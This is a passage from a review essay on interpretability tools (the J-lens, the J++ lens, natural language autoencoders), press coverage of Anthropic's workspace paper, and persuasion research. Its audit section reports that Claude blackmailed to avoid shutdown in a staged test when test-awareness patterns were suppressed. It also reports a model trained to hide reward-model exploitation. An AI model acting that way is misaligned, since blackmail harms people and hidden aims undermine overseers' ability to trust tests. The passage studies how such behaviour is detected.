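The logit lens, an older method, is the obvious baseline. It applies W directly to an intermediate activation, as if every layer already used the last layer's format. Gurnee and colleagues compared it with the J-lens on six sets of prompts for which they knew the unspoken intermediate concept. The J-lens found the concept more reliably in all six, though by only a modest margin in two. They acknowledged that the logit lens captures much of the same structure and is very useful in practice. A third method, the tuned lens, did worst. It learns to predict the model's final output, so it tends to show the final answer instead of the intermediate steps.

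The comparison supports the J-lens as an improvement to an existing tool. It also takes little computation, since averaging over as few as ten texts was enough to outperform both other methods. However, the lens can show only concepts that have a single entry in the model's vocabulary. "Blackmail" appears as the fragment "black", and a reader has to guess the rest. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the three are related. Some readouts make no sense, and the researchers had not measured how often this happens.

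Readouts from roughly the first third of the layers were mostly noise. A follow-up method called the R-lens was designed to make them more faithful. It traced influence backwards through the network using layerwise relevance propagation, a set of rules for dividing credit for an output among the numbers that produced it, instead of ordinary gradients.

The J++ lens, presented in *Circuits Updates* in October (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026), adopts this change and corrects another problem with the original average, which gives every position in the sample texts equal weight even though some contribute very noisy gradients. The J++ lens sorts activations into clusters, calculates a Jacobian for each cluster, and learns how much weight to give each one. In practice, the weights mostly discard clusters that produce bad readouts. A final filter removes words that keep appearing for no good reason.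 In Ayonrinde and Lindsey's tests, the J++ lens found intermediate concepts more reliably than either the J-lens or the R-lens, but they asked readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments that a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

### Is it a workspace?

Gurnee and colleagues called the J-space a "global workspace", after a theory of consciousness in which the brain has many specialised processors that work unconsciously, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that all of them can read from. They claimed that the J-space does several of the workspace's jobs, such as making information available for speech and reasoning, but took no position on whether Claude has experiences.

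Aran Nayebi, who studies AI and neuroscience at Carnegie Mellon University, objected that one would expect such structure in any trained next-word predictor. The paper's results partly support him. The J-space was present before the training that turns a next-word predictor into an assistant, and the researchers concluded that next-word prediction alone is enough to produce it.

Nanda explains why one might expect this. To work out (3 + 4) × 2 in one pass, a model has to store 7 somewhere between its layers. If many parts of the model produce or use the same concept, sharing one direction for it is efficient. For example, a model processing "Michael Jordan" retrieves "basketball" whether or not a later question is about his sport. Storing that fact in a standard form lets later layers use it in many ways.

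This makes the existence of some working memory less surprising, but it gives no reason to expect a lens based on output words to find it. Models could have stored intermediate results in a completely different form from the one they use to produce words. Nanda had expected a working memory and considered the paper's evidence for one overwhelming. He was less sure of its more detailed claims about how that memory is organised.

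Ravid Shwartz Ziv, a machine-learning researcher at New York University, objected that the neuroscience framing adds nothing to the results. The main findings do make sense without it, since one can say, without mentioning consciousness, that Claude stores intermediate results in directions that many parts of the network read. Nanda also considered the comparison with a global workspace the least interesting of the paper's claims.

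But the framing did lead to new experiments. Anthropic had invited several outside experts to comment, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* records that Anthropic's paper was still changing while the two were writing, partly in response to their questions.

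Dehaene and Naccache (2026) pointed out in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the draft had not shown "ignition". In people, a faint stimulus either enters awareness or fades, with little in between. They suggested giving the model stimuli of different strengths and looking for a sudden switch.

Anthropic's team ran a version of this test by blending the numerical codes for two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". If e(A) and e(B) are the codes, the model received

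(1 − α) e(B) + α e(A)

with α varying from 0 to 1. In the early layers, the activations shifted smoothly as α rose. From about 38% of the way through the model, they stayed close to one country and then jumped to the other. This is roughly where the J-lens readouts start to make sense. But the jump also appeared in the activations as a whole, and the paper cites earlier work that found similar sharp boundaries in the middle layers of language models. The result fits the workspace theory without being specific to it, although the switch was somewhat sharper in the J-space.

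In another test the neuroscientists suggested, Claude read a passage that implied France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, and was asked to name either that country or a different one. Removing the "France" pattern from the early part of the workspace hardly affected Claude's ability to name France, but when asked for a different country, it named France about five times as often as before. This result is more distinctive because no one would expect it from a simple word detector. It fits the theory, which associates the workspace with deliberately holding back an automatic response.

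Dehaene and Naccache called the paper "a landmark in consciousness research", though they have an interest in a result that extends their theory to machines. They also listed important differences between Claude and a brain. Claude has no loops that keep activity going by themselves, no body and no lasting memory of a conversation. Its J-space seemed able to hold about 25 concepts, compared with three or four items in human working memory. Further analysis grouped related words and reduced the count to about six coherent ideas.

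The neuroscientist Erik Hoel was much more hostile. In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* (Hoel, 2026), he called the J-space an "unfalsifiable tracker of consciousness" and objected to starting from what a system can put into words. His criticism is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the J-space to measure consciousness, but it has less force against the swap experiments, which could have failed and sometimes did.

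Gurnee and colleagues divide the model into early layers that process input, a middle band that acts as the workspace and late layers that prepare output. According to the newsletter article *Anthropic’s global workvibes theory*, Hoel also reported that open models showed no such clear division when he used Anthropic's own code. Nanda did find bands in Qwen, but they were less clean than in Claude, and two or three overlapped where the workspace should be. Gurnee and colleagues described their choice of the upper boundary as "somewhat post-hoc". The three-part division is therefore among the less secure results, but the evidence that Claude uses unspoken intermediate concepts does not depend on it.

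### Using the J-lens in audits

Anthropic's main practical reason for reading a model's unspoken words is to catch concealed behaviour. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. The words "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-lens before the model had written anything, which suggested that it had recognised the scenario as staged. It never attempted blackmail under normal conditions, but sometimes did when the researchers removed patterns related to being tested.

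Nanda found the readout fairly persuasive but was more cautious about the intervention. Removing the patterns also makes the model less likely to write words such as "fake", and writing those words can affect what it does next. The intervention might therefore have changed the model's behaviour by changing its visible reasoning, rather than by removing an unstated belief.

Another test used a model that researchers had trained to exploit the biases of the automatic judges in its training, and to hide this aim. "Reward" and "bias" kept appearing in its J-lens readouts, even when someone asked it to multiply 17 by 23. The logit lens didn't reveal either word, and neither appeared in the J-lens readouts of a version without the hidden aim. Nanda was impressed but noted that training a model on such a narrow subject may make it think about that subject all the time. A model that acquired a bad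 aim by accident might be harder to catch.

In another of the paper's experiments, an AI agent used the J-lens to investigate other models. By Nanda's reading, the J-lens helped moderately more than sparse autoencoders, and in some settings about as much as natural language autoencoders, Anthropic's method from two months earlier. It did much worse on cases of language switching and cheating on tasks. He recommended using the J-lens to find possible explanations and wanted more data on its false positives. Gurnee and colleagues also warned that a model's bad habit could become automatic enough to bypass the J-space.

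### Turning activations into sentences

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) announced the May method under the subtitle "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". Instead of a list of words, it produces paragraphs. It uses two language models, both of which start as copies of the one under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation h and writes an explanation z. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the explanation and has to produce the original activation. Training reduces the average of

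‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstructor's attempt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured success by the share of variation that the reconstruction recovers. If the average squared distance between an activation and the overall mean is 10, and the average squared error is 3, that share is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. The trained systems reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

This formula doesn't reward an explanation for being true or even readable, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. When the researchers started from plain copies, the verbalizer wrote nonsense, so they first trained it on summaries of text written by Claude Opus 4.5. A penalty for drifting too far from ordinary writing then kept the explanations readable, but a fluent explanation can look more trustworthy than it is.

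False details are common enough that the researchers discuss them at length. For a text about a historical dynasty, an explanation might name a king whom the text never mentions. Training would permit this because naming a king from the right dynasty helps the reconstructor produce roughly the right activation, which earns partial credit. For the carrot couplet, the explanation at the line break mentioned a rabbit several times, but also a heading, "Foolish poetry!", that was not in the prompt. The researchers read explanations for their general themes and gave more weight to claims that recurred at several neighbouring words, because they had found such claims more likely to be true.

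### Checking the explanations

The researchers also used the couplet as a test. They edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other, and added the difference to Claude's activations at the line break. When the added difference was strong enough, Claude stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". The steering worked only about half the time and sometimes produced odd lines, such as one about a mouse in the house of a cat.

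This shows that the reconstructor can turn words into directions that affect Claude in the expected way. It is weaker evidence that the original explanation was accurate, because adding a "mouse" direction might change the rhyme even if the verbalizer had been wrong about the rabbit. The 2025 graph of the same couplet makes that error unlikely here, but most explanations have no earlier result to support them.

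The most convincing check of the explanations came from a real fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it replied in Russian to a distressed user who had mentioned vodka. The explanations repeatedly suggested that Claude took the user for a native Russian speaker, even before the word "vodka" appeared. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not stop the Russian reply. The researchers then searched the training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. Because this data existed independently of the method, the search could have proved the explanations wrong.

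It was harder to check whether Claude silently believed it was being tested, because no record of its beliefs exists. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead checked whether the explanations varied as expected. The explanations mentioned testing more often for evaluation transcripts than for real conversations, and less often after the researchers made the evaluations more realistic. This is reasonable evidence that the method responds to something relevant. However, a verbalizer that responded only to artificial-looking text would pass both checks, even if Claude had drawn no conclusion from that text.

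Nanda was not fully convinced that the method detects such beliefs well. He thought its agreement with the J-lens somewhat supported both methods, but less than agreement between two unrelated methods would, because both probably rely on how the model represents words. This also affects the J-lens agent's test scores, since the correct answers in those cases came partly from natural language autoencoders.

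Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' benchmark avoids this problem, because researchers had built the misaligned model and knew what was wrong with it. The agents that beat the baselines could find the root cause without seeing the data that had caused the misalignment, which earlier agents had needed. The benchmark used only one model, with a deliberate fault, but the agents had to reach a conclusion that was either right or wrong.

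## How the press described the demonstrations

General readers usually learn about interpretability research from journalists. The closest thing to a systematic study of this coverage is *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), which looked at AI news as a whole. J. Scott Brennen and colleagues at the University of Oxford examined eight months of reporting in six British outlets and found that nearly 60% of the articles were about the industry's own products, announcements or initiatives.

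Nobody appears to have done a similar count for interpretability, so this section relies on a hand-picked sample of articles. July 2026 and technology sites are heavily over-represented, and striking headlines are easier to find than dull ones. The sample is good evidence of how particular outlets changed a claim and where they got their wording, but not of how common a mistake was or how many people read it.

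### Dreams and a bridge

Press coverage of DeepDream took the language of dreaming from Google. In a June 2015 post, Google's engineers captioned images made from random noise as neural network "dreams", and in July Google released the code under the name DeepDream. The Guardian headlined its story on the first pictures "Yes, androids do dream of electric sheep", a play on the title of a Philip K. Dick novel. A line below the headline roughly explained the method, saying that Google had set up a feedback loop in an image-recognition network. In December the journalist Steven Levy titled his long account *Inside Deep Dreams: How Google Made Its Computers Go Crazy*.

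DeepDream produced images only after a user chose a photograph and a layer. Calling this a dream obscured the user's role, because it suggested a mind producing images by itself while it rests. The metaphor probably did little harm, since few readers would have taken it literally.

In May 2024, Anthropic titled its summary of the sparse autoencoder paper *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model*, and it used "mind" again, in quotation marks, when it announced Golden Gate Claude. Kirby repeated the phrase "map the mind" in *Interpreting Interpretability*, a blog post for general readers, and noted a lot of interest from people without a technical background. Kirby also pointed readers to a New York Times summary with the restrained headline "A.I.'s Black Boxes Just Got a Little Less Mysterious".

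The newspaper's technology podcast, *Hard Fork*, was less restrained. At the end of May, it had Josh Batson, one of the Anthropic researchers behind the paper, as a guest and presented the bridge experiment as a major breakthrough in understanding how language models work. The research was a real advance, but being able to amplify one feature is weak evidence of how well researchers understood the rest of the model.

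People who wrote about trying the chatbot made smaller claims. Willison called it "absurdly fun and weird" and explained that Anthropic had boosted one feature inside an "opaque blob". In *Interpreting LLMs by Anthropic* (2024), UCSF NeuroAI Lab, a university group outside the company, found the behaviour fascinating and put "believing" in quotation marks when describing how the chatbot took the bridge for its own body. The group also concluded that somebody could steer a model to favour a particular politician, a possibility Anthropic had not advertised. Anthropic's later tests of political features supported this concern, although written instructions worked about as well.

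Anthropic later used the bridge demonstration in an information sheet for business customers. It suggested that the demonstration might point towards users having much more control over AI models, but warned that the research was at an early stage and needed much more work before the techniques were practical. Potential buyers therefore got a plainer warning than the podcast's listeners, who heard about a "major breakthrough".

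### Headlines about a workspace

Anthropic released *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* on 6 July 2026, together with a blog post, a video, posts on X and invited commentaries. Most of the mental language in the press coverage already appeared in this material. The paper's introduction begins by comparing the mind to an ocean. In the blog post, Anthropic wrote that a word in the J-space is on Claude's mind, and that the method shows "what Claude is thinking but not saying". It also described Claude's internals as "reminiscent of our own minds".

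Several outlets avoided fully endorsing these claims in their headlines. Martindale (2026), in *Anthropic says it can read Claude's 'thoughts'*, attributed the claim to the company and put "thoughts" in quotation marks. Ubergizmo (2026) phrased its headline as a question, *Can We See AI Think?* Tahir (2026), in *Anthropic study reveals the hidden 'mind' of Claude AI*, put "mind" in quotation marks, but "reveals" implies that there was a mind to find.

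Other headlines gave Claude a more active role. Axios ran *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026), and Tom's Guide ran *'We can find what Claude is thinking, but not telling us'* and went on to report that the AI had "created its own brain space". Anthropic had written, accurately, that the J-space emerged during training without anyone designing it. The phrase "created its own" is inaccurate because training adjusts a model's weights, and the model doesn't decide what to build.

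A third group of headlines was about consciousness:

- Boykey Sidley (2026), in *Crossed Wires*, a column in South Africa's Daily Maverick, wrote that "a ghost in the machine finally emerges". The title in the web page's code was milder: "a window into machine thinking".
- ifeng's *刚刚，Anthropic发现Claude“长出”意识！谷歌DeepMind科学家点赞* (2026) translates roughly as "Anthropic has just discovered that Claude 'grew' consciousness! Google DeepMind scientist approves".
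- Wallstreetcn's *Claude的脑子里，也长出了一块「意识」* means that a piece of "consciousness" has grown in Claude's brain too.
- oumuamua, in *A Silent Workspace In Claude Mirrors Key Features of Human Consciousness*, passed on VentureBeat's headline to readers of the discussion site Slashdot. The summary called the J-space a "functional digital equivalent" of the brain's workspace, where the paper had claimed only an analogy.

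The paper itself discussed consciousness, and Axios counted more than 200 uses of the word "conscious" in it. Dehaene and Naccache, whom Anthropic had invited to comment, hold that a machine would be conscious if it had a global workspace that could select information for flexible use and monitor itself. On their view, evidence of a workspace bears directly on whether Claude is conscious. Gurnee and colleagues used the narrower idea of access consciousness, which means only that information is available for reasoning, speech and action. They took no position on whether this involves experience. A reporter who read both the paper and the commentary could have written either account in good faith.

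The press had already connected interpretability with consciousness. Scientific American's *Can a Chatbot be Conscious?*, an article about Anthropic's interpretability work on Claude 4, opened with the chatbot's statement that it was uncertain whether it was conscious. That statement is poor evidence of whether it is, because a model trained on human writing can produce such a sentence whether or not it has experiences.

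### What happened to the caveats

Press coverage often kept Anthropic's main caveat in some form, but it changed the wording and several of the findings. Max (2026), in *别睡了，Anthropic今天凌晨发的东西，可能是AGI竞赛的分水岭*, told readers not to go to sleep because the paper might be a watershed in the race to build human-level AI. Huxiu's *Anthropic的最新研究，真的说明Claude有内心世界吗？* (2026), republished from a WeChat account, asked whether the research really shows that Claude has an inner world. The headline furthest from the experiments was Atlantico's *IA : Anthropic annonce que Claude pense de manière autonome même sans prompt* (2026), which translates as "AI: Anthropic announces that Claude thinks autonomously even without a prompt".

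| Outlet or writer | What appeared in the article | What Anthropic had published |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tahir | There is no evidence that Claude has human-like consciousness | The experiments do not show experiences, and perhaps no experiment could |
| Wallstreetcn | Anthropic stresses that real AI consciousness is still very far off | Anthropic is "not sure that we've crossed that bridge yet" |
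| ifeng | Neel Nanda's team reproduced all the core conclusions on an open model | Nanda's commentary replicated some of the findings |
| Huxiu | Without the signs that it was being tested, Claude made the threat | Claude threatened blackmail some of the time |
| Max | Researchers found the physical location where thinking happens | Researchers found a collection of patterns in Claude's activations |
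| Atlantico | Claude thinks autonomously even without a prompt | Unspoken concepts appeared while Claude processed prompts |

Surprisingly, the first two changes made Anthropic sound more certain that Claude is *not* conscious. Tahir turned a statement about the limits of the experiments into one about all the evidence. Wallstreetcn's summary replaced an open question with a long wait. Counting the articles that contained a disclaimer would miss both changes. Tahir also wrote that Claude's processes "do demonstrate" access consciousness, where Anthropic had written that the J-space "appears to support" the functions of access consciousness.

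ifeng's mistake matters more for judging the science. Nanda had failed to reproduce the poetry and arithmetic results. A reader who saw his approval beside the word "consciousness" in the headline would also reasonably have supposed that he endorsed the comparison with a global workspace, the part he cared about least.

Max compared the J-lens with an fMRI scan, a comparison that isn't in Anthropic's blog post. A scan shows activity in places in the brain, which may explain the description of the J-space as a "physical location". One commenter on the forum LessWrong praised the lens as a tool but pointed out that, taken as a linear space, the J-space is just the residual stream. The vocabulary has far more words than the stream has numbers, so combining word patterns without limit could produce practically any activation. The J-space is distinguished by a limit on how many patterns may combine,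 and that limit doesn't define a location. Max also suggested that the paper explained why several prominent researchers had recently joined Anthropic, though the main evidence was the timing.

### Warnings about the publicity

In *Anthropic Releases Paper About Claude's Mental 'Workspace.' Don't Read It Uncritically*, written within hours of the release, Gizmodo writer Pearl (2026) objected to the language used to publicize the paper. He said that debunking the research itself was above his pay grade. Anthropic had posted on X that Claude could be seen reasoning "in its head", and Pearl asked whether anyone would say that a model doing simple arithmetic had "counted on its fingers". He found the video worse, because its narrator said that Claude "even thought about its own thinking" and "couldn't help itself".

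Pearl quoted Anthropic's caveat about experience in full, but he thought the surrounding language would lead a less attentive reader to believe that the researchers had found consciousness, or nearly so. He noted that this came just in time for Anthropic's stock market flotation. His criticism of the video is fair, but it is weaker against phrases such as "hold a concept in mind". Pearl wrote that a prompt could equally tell Claude to hop on one foot, which would not mean that it had feet. But besides giving Claude an instruction, the researchers read intermediate results from its activations, changed them, and often got the answer expected from the change. This suggests that they were measuring something real, though "in mind" may be a poor name for it.

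Huxiu's article made the complaint more strongly, arguing that readers absorb the associations with consciousness throughout the report, so the disclaimer at the end acts as a shield rather than a real limit on the conclusion. But Anthropic also put a disclaimer near the beginning of its post, before describing any experiments. The article's writer called the paper "not long", while other accounts described it as extremely long or book-length, so the writer may have relied mostly on the blog post.

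The same writer complained that the story about consciousness had drawn attention away from a more important result, Claude's recognition of a staged safety test. If a model can tell when it is being tested, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. The complaint is largely right about the headlines, none of which mentioned the test, but it is less fair to Anthropic, which made the test the first example in its section on monitoring and used the word "concerningly" about the result. Huxiu did not report how often the behaviour changed. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the rate of blackmail rose from 0% to 7% when researchers suppressed the relevant patterns. The increase is worrying, though Claude still refrained in most trials.

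Criticism spread much as the original claims had. On the afternoon of 7 July, InternetUA's *Нове дослідження Anthropic розпалило суперечки про свідомість Claude* (2026) reported a lively dispute in which unnamed "critics" objected to phrases such as "holds something in its head". These objections closely resemble Pearl's, published the night before. If he was the source, the article presented one blogger, who had disclaimed any expertise, as several critics. The Ukrainian article was otherwise careful, reporting that Anthropic did not claim Claude was conscious and that no existing method could settle the question.

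None of these three critical articles quoted an outside researcher who had examined the experiments, and Tahir quoted only Anthropic. ifeng did cite one, Nanda, who was among the experts Anthropic had invited to comment. Inviting them was good practice because it gave reporters access to informed reservations on the day of release, but it also meant that Anthropic had chosen the outsiders who were easiest to quote.

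More detailed commentary was usually more measured. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *No Space Like J-Space*, called the paper "very cool" and encouraged people to read it. *J-Space*, an article on the AI platform Hugging Face, began by expressing weariness at another claim to have read a model's mind, then argued that the result was "both more serious and less sensational" than that. Hoel, by contrast, treated the paper as an attempt to track consciousness and attacked it on those grounds.

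In an August 2026 article for IBM, *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI*, Bergmann observed that both supporters and critics had frequently taken Anthropic to be claiming that its models were conscious, when it had actually drawn an analogy between activations and conscious access. The illustration above the article nevertheless showed a black cube with a thought bubble, and Tom's Hardware had illustrated its story with a face and a "galaxy brain". There is no obvious way to draw such an analogy, and neither picture came with a caveat.

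### Longer accounts

A long article has room to discuss limitations, even under an extravagant headline. In November 2023, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander introduced Anthropic's first sparse autoencoder results to a large audience in *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He joked that the company claimed to have "gazed inside an AI and seen its soul", then explained superposition with diagrams and described a feature for God in a model with 512 neurons.

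Alexander warned that he might barely understand the subject. He also said that people had graded the features subjectively, that the model was tiny, and that interpreting a large model might cost more than training it. Near the end he mocked his own enthusiasm for a separate paper about superposition in brains. He joked that its claim had to be true because otherwise "it would be unfair", while acknowledging that the paper was a single study without peer review and that the claim was a surprising one in "a hype-filled field".

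He was too confident when he wrote that the features "meant one specific thing", even though he had noticed that the God feature also made "-zilla" more likely as the next piece of text. He put this down to the model's small size and expected a larger set of features to separate God from Godzilla.

In 2026 Alexander revised that account in Astral Codex Ten. He recalled that researchers had been optimistic in 2023 but were "confused and miserable" again by 2024 and 2025. He wrote that a feature labelled "God" might respond to anything vaguely religious, or to text with no logical connection to religion. Different teams had produced different maps of the same model, and practical uses had generally failed to beat simpler methods. He explained the J-lens at length, this time telling readers that access consciousness "doesn't imply the model has experience or a soul". He concluded that current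 tools could "help around the edges" but that nobody should rely on them as a solution.

In February 2026, the New Yorker published Lewis-Kraus's profile *What Is Claude?*, which he reported from inside Anthropic under staff escort. The summary under the title described researchers examining Claude's "neurons" and "putting it on the therapy couch". "Neurons" is the ordinary technical term, but the therapy couch was the magazine's own metaphor. One reader objected that such language "feeds into the ideology and the sales pitch".

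Lewis-Kraus began the article by calling a language model "nothing more than a monumental pile of small numbers". Early on, he cited Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, who argues that it is acceptable not to know whether these systems are intelligent. He also quoted critics who dismiss them as "stochastic parrots", and so included a wider range of outside opinion than the short news reports did. He defined interpretability broadly, as the study of both how language models function and "what they even are". Much of the opening describes Claude's attempts to run an office vending machine, during which it invented a phone call and lost money on tungsten cubes. These scenes show Claude's behavior, which can be observed without access to its activations, so readers could easily come to think of interpretability as the study of Claude's personality.

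On 12 January 2026, MIT Technology Review (2026) included mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that tries to reverse-engineer networks, in its annual list of ten breakthrough technologies. The magazine describes the listed innovations as "poised to make the greatest impact", so the choice was partly a forecast. The list appeared about six weeks after Google DeepMind's team announced its turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering, and a year after prompting easily beat sparse autoencoders in AxBench. The editors may still be right, because a technology can become important after its first methods disappoint, but these developments show that the listing did not reflect agreement among specialists that the methods worked.

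"Breakthrough" was by then a familiar word for this research. The podcast had used it for the bridge demonstration in 2024, and Alexander later used it for the 2023 results. In August 2026, Bergmann called the J-lens "the latest breakthrough" and wrote that until then "we couldn't make sense of" the intermediate stages of a model's processing. But the logit lens had provided readings of those stages for years, and the two earlier results called breakthroughs had both involved sparse autoencoders.

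## Experiments on whether explanations and pictures persuade people

Finding out whether material about interpretability changes people's minds takes an experiment, because press articles show only what people could have read. In the experiment closest to a public demonstration, *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), 80 online participants wrote instructions for a chatbot that would support people through difficult times. A program ran the instructions through a small open model and scored the model's activations for traits such as empathy, toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The researchers found the direction for each trait using a difference in means, as in AxBench.

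Before chatting, 42 participants saw their chatbot's trait scores as a colourful wheel, while the other 38 saw only definitions of the traits. After ten minutes of chat, the first group rated their trust in the chatbot at 5.60 out of 7 and the second at 5.13. The difference is 0.46 standard deviations (a measure of how much individual ratings vary), which psychologists would call small to medium.

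Karny and colleagues concluded that the wheel significantly increased trust, but the evidence is weak. The first group already trusted the chatbot somewhat more before seeing the wheel. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but judging by the published test results it was about 0.29 of a standard deviation, well over half the size of the difference afterwards. The change in trust from before to after did not differ significantly between the groups. The difference afterwards was only just significant (p = 0.042), and it was one of ten comparisons on the questionnaire.

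Participants liked the wheel, which showed the model's activations. They rated its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to see it again at 6.05. But they revised their instructions no more often than the other group, ended up with similar chatbots, and felt no better able to predict unintended behaviour.

Steering lets people change a model as well as look at it. In *From Attribution to Action* (2026), eight participants first saw which features had contributed to a model's predictions, then altered those features and watched the predictions change. At first, two expressed strong trust because the explanations seemed plausible and coherent. After steering, six based their trust on how the model had responded. One said that two tasks were not enough and asked for results on a full test set. Everyone did the two stages in the same order, so practice may account for some of the change,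 but the results tentatively suggest that hands-on demonstrations encourage people to look for better evidence.

### Beliefs about minds

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 470 American adults to watch no video or one of three videos about language models, each under five minutes long. One explained how the models generate text, another presented them as tools, and the third presented them as potential companions with intentions. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things or feeling tired.

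The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. Ratings for emotional capacities rose from 1.62 to 2.15, still near the bottom of the scale. The effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities mentioned in the video, so viewers were inferring more than the video had told them. The effect appeared again nine months later in a new sample of 604 people.

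The video about how models work is more relevant to interpretability. Its viewers were no less likely than people who saw no video to credit models with mental capacities. But they felt more positive about language models (4.98 compared with 4.48) and more confident that they could get one to do what they wanted (5.15 compared with 4.70). In the second study, viewers were also less likely to accept self-contradictory answers. Explaining how models work can apparently make people like them more and also be more careful with them.

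Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested the kind of wording that critics of the J-lens publicity objected to in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They edited real articles into two versions of a seven- or eight-page packet with the same content. Where one version had the phrase that nobody fully understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Each of the 718 participants read a packet about either language models or recommendation systems, and answered questions before and after about responsibility for harm, loss of control, jobs, safety testing and AI's effect on society.

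The wording made little difference. The researchers used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. When they combined the data for the two technologies, the Bayes factors favoured no effect for 12 of 13 outcomes and were inconclusive for the other.

Another 97 people read articles warning of catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, they had a worse view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. This group had no control group of its own. The safety-testing questions also changed between the two surveys, so the drop in confidence may partly be due to that change. The question about society stayed the same, and the Bayes factor in favour of a change in people's answers to it was about 147,000.

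The two studies are easy to reconcile because Chen and colleagues changed what the video claimed about language models, whereas Hou and colleagues changed only the wording of the claims. Hou and colleagues also didn't ask participants whether AI has a mind. On this evidence, writing in a headline that Claude "thinks" probably matters less than claiming in an article that researchers have found a workspace like the one in the human brain.

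### Brain talk and brain pictures

Psychologists have asked a similar question about neuroscience for much longer. In 2008 Deena Skolnick Weisberg and colleagues gave people descriptions of psychological findings, each with a good or bad explanation, and asked how satisfying the explanation was. One description said that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that they struggle to take someone else's point of view. The bad one merely said that people make more mistakes when judging what others know. Some versions added that brain scans had linked the effect to circuits in the frontal lobe, which doesn't explain why it happens.

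*Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which irrelevant brain information made bad explanations more satisfying to 81 novices and 22 students on a neuroscience course. It did not have this effect on 48 experts, who found good explanations less satisfying when they contained the irrelevant information.

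Also in 2008, David McCabe and Alan Castel reported a similar effect for pictures of brains. According to *Empirical neuroenchantment*, they found that people saw more scientific merit in research when it came with a brain image than with a bar graph or plain text. In their third experiment, participants read a news article about using brain scans to detect lies, with or without a picture of frontal-lobe activity. The picture raised agreement with the article's conclusion by 0.26 points on a four-point scale, or 0.40 standard deviations.

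Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, wanted to build on the 2008 finding but had trouble reproducing it. They ran the 2008 study's third experiment ten more times, on paper and online, with 1,971 people in all. Combining their results with the original data gave an average effect of 0.07 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.14. By then other researchers had exaggerated the 2008 finding, and one had written in a medical journal that brain images "can be extremely misleading".

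The effect of language replicated better. Michael and colleagues repeated the test of bad explanations five times, with 797 people. When these experiments were combined with the original study, the estimated effect of irrelevant neuroscience was 0.40 points on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.57). A later meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin, covering 60 experiments and about 13,800 people, also found a mild effect, according to Väth and colleagues.

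Michael and colleagues suggest two reasons why a sentence about the brain would work better than a picture of one. The news article was already about brain scans, so its text may have persuaded readers before they looked at the picture. A patch of frontal-lobe activity also means little to someone who doesn't know what the frontal lobes do, whereas a diagram of a bicycle pump helps people understand the pump. The questions differed too, and it is easier to call an explanation satisfying than to agree that brain scans can detect lies.

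By this reasoning, Anthropic's diagram of the carrot couplet should persuade more people than a DeepDream image, which is more like the brain scan. The diagram is more like the bicycle pump, because a reader can follow "rabbit" from the plan to the rhyme. It would probably persuade more people even if its labels were wrong.

Experts seem somewhat less swayed by brain information. Väth and colleagues ran an online study with 430 people, from those without a high school diploma to neuroscience professors, and brain information raised ratings mainly among the less expert. But even students do not always show this effect. Over 14 years, the same group tested one of the 2008 explanations on 887 biology and biochemistry undergraduates. On a scale from −2 to 2, the brain sentence lowered the good explanation's average rating from 0.83 to 0.28 and hardly changed the bad one's, from −0.04 to 0.07.

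The effect extends beyond neuroscience. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* (Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor, 2018) describes an earlier experiment by the same researchers that covered six sciences. People preferred explanations that included irrelevant language from the next more basic science, such as chemistry in an explanation of biology. The preference was somewhat stronger when the explanation was of psychology and the irrelevant language came from neuroscience. An explanation of a chatbot's reply in terms of the features in its activations also draws on a more basic level, so it may benefit from the same preference.

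People's prior beliefs also affect how they judge evidence. Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, gave participants a newspaper article about a neuroscience study. Participants judged the study sound when its result agreed with their prior beliefs and criticised it when it didn't. Someone who already suspects that Claude is conscious may therefore find the J-lens results more convincing than a sceptic does, however the press describes them.

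Extra scientific detail can also be a good reason to change one's mind. Jarrett, writing for the British Psychological Society, objected to a similar study of articles about education because the added brain findings came from real research and supported the articles' claims. Likewise, a reader who learns that researchers changed the planned word, and then believes that Claude plans its rhymes, is responding to evidence.

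### Explanations of AI answers

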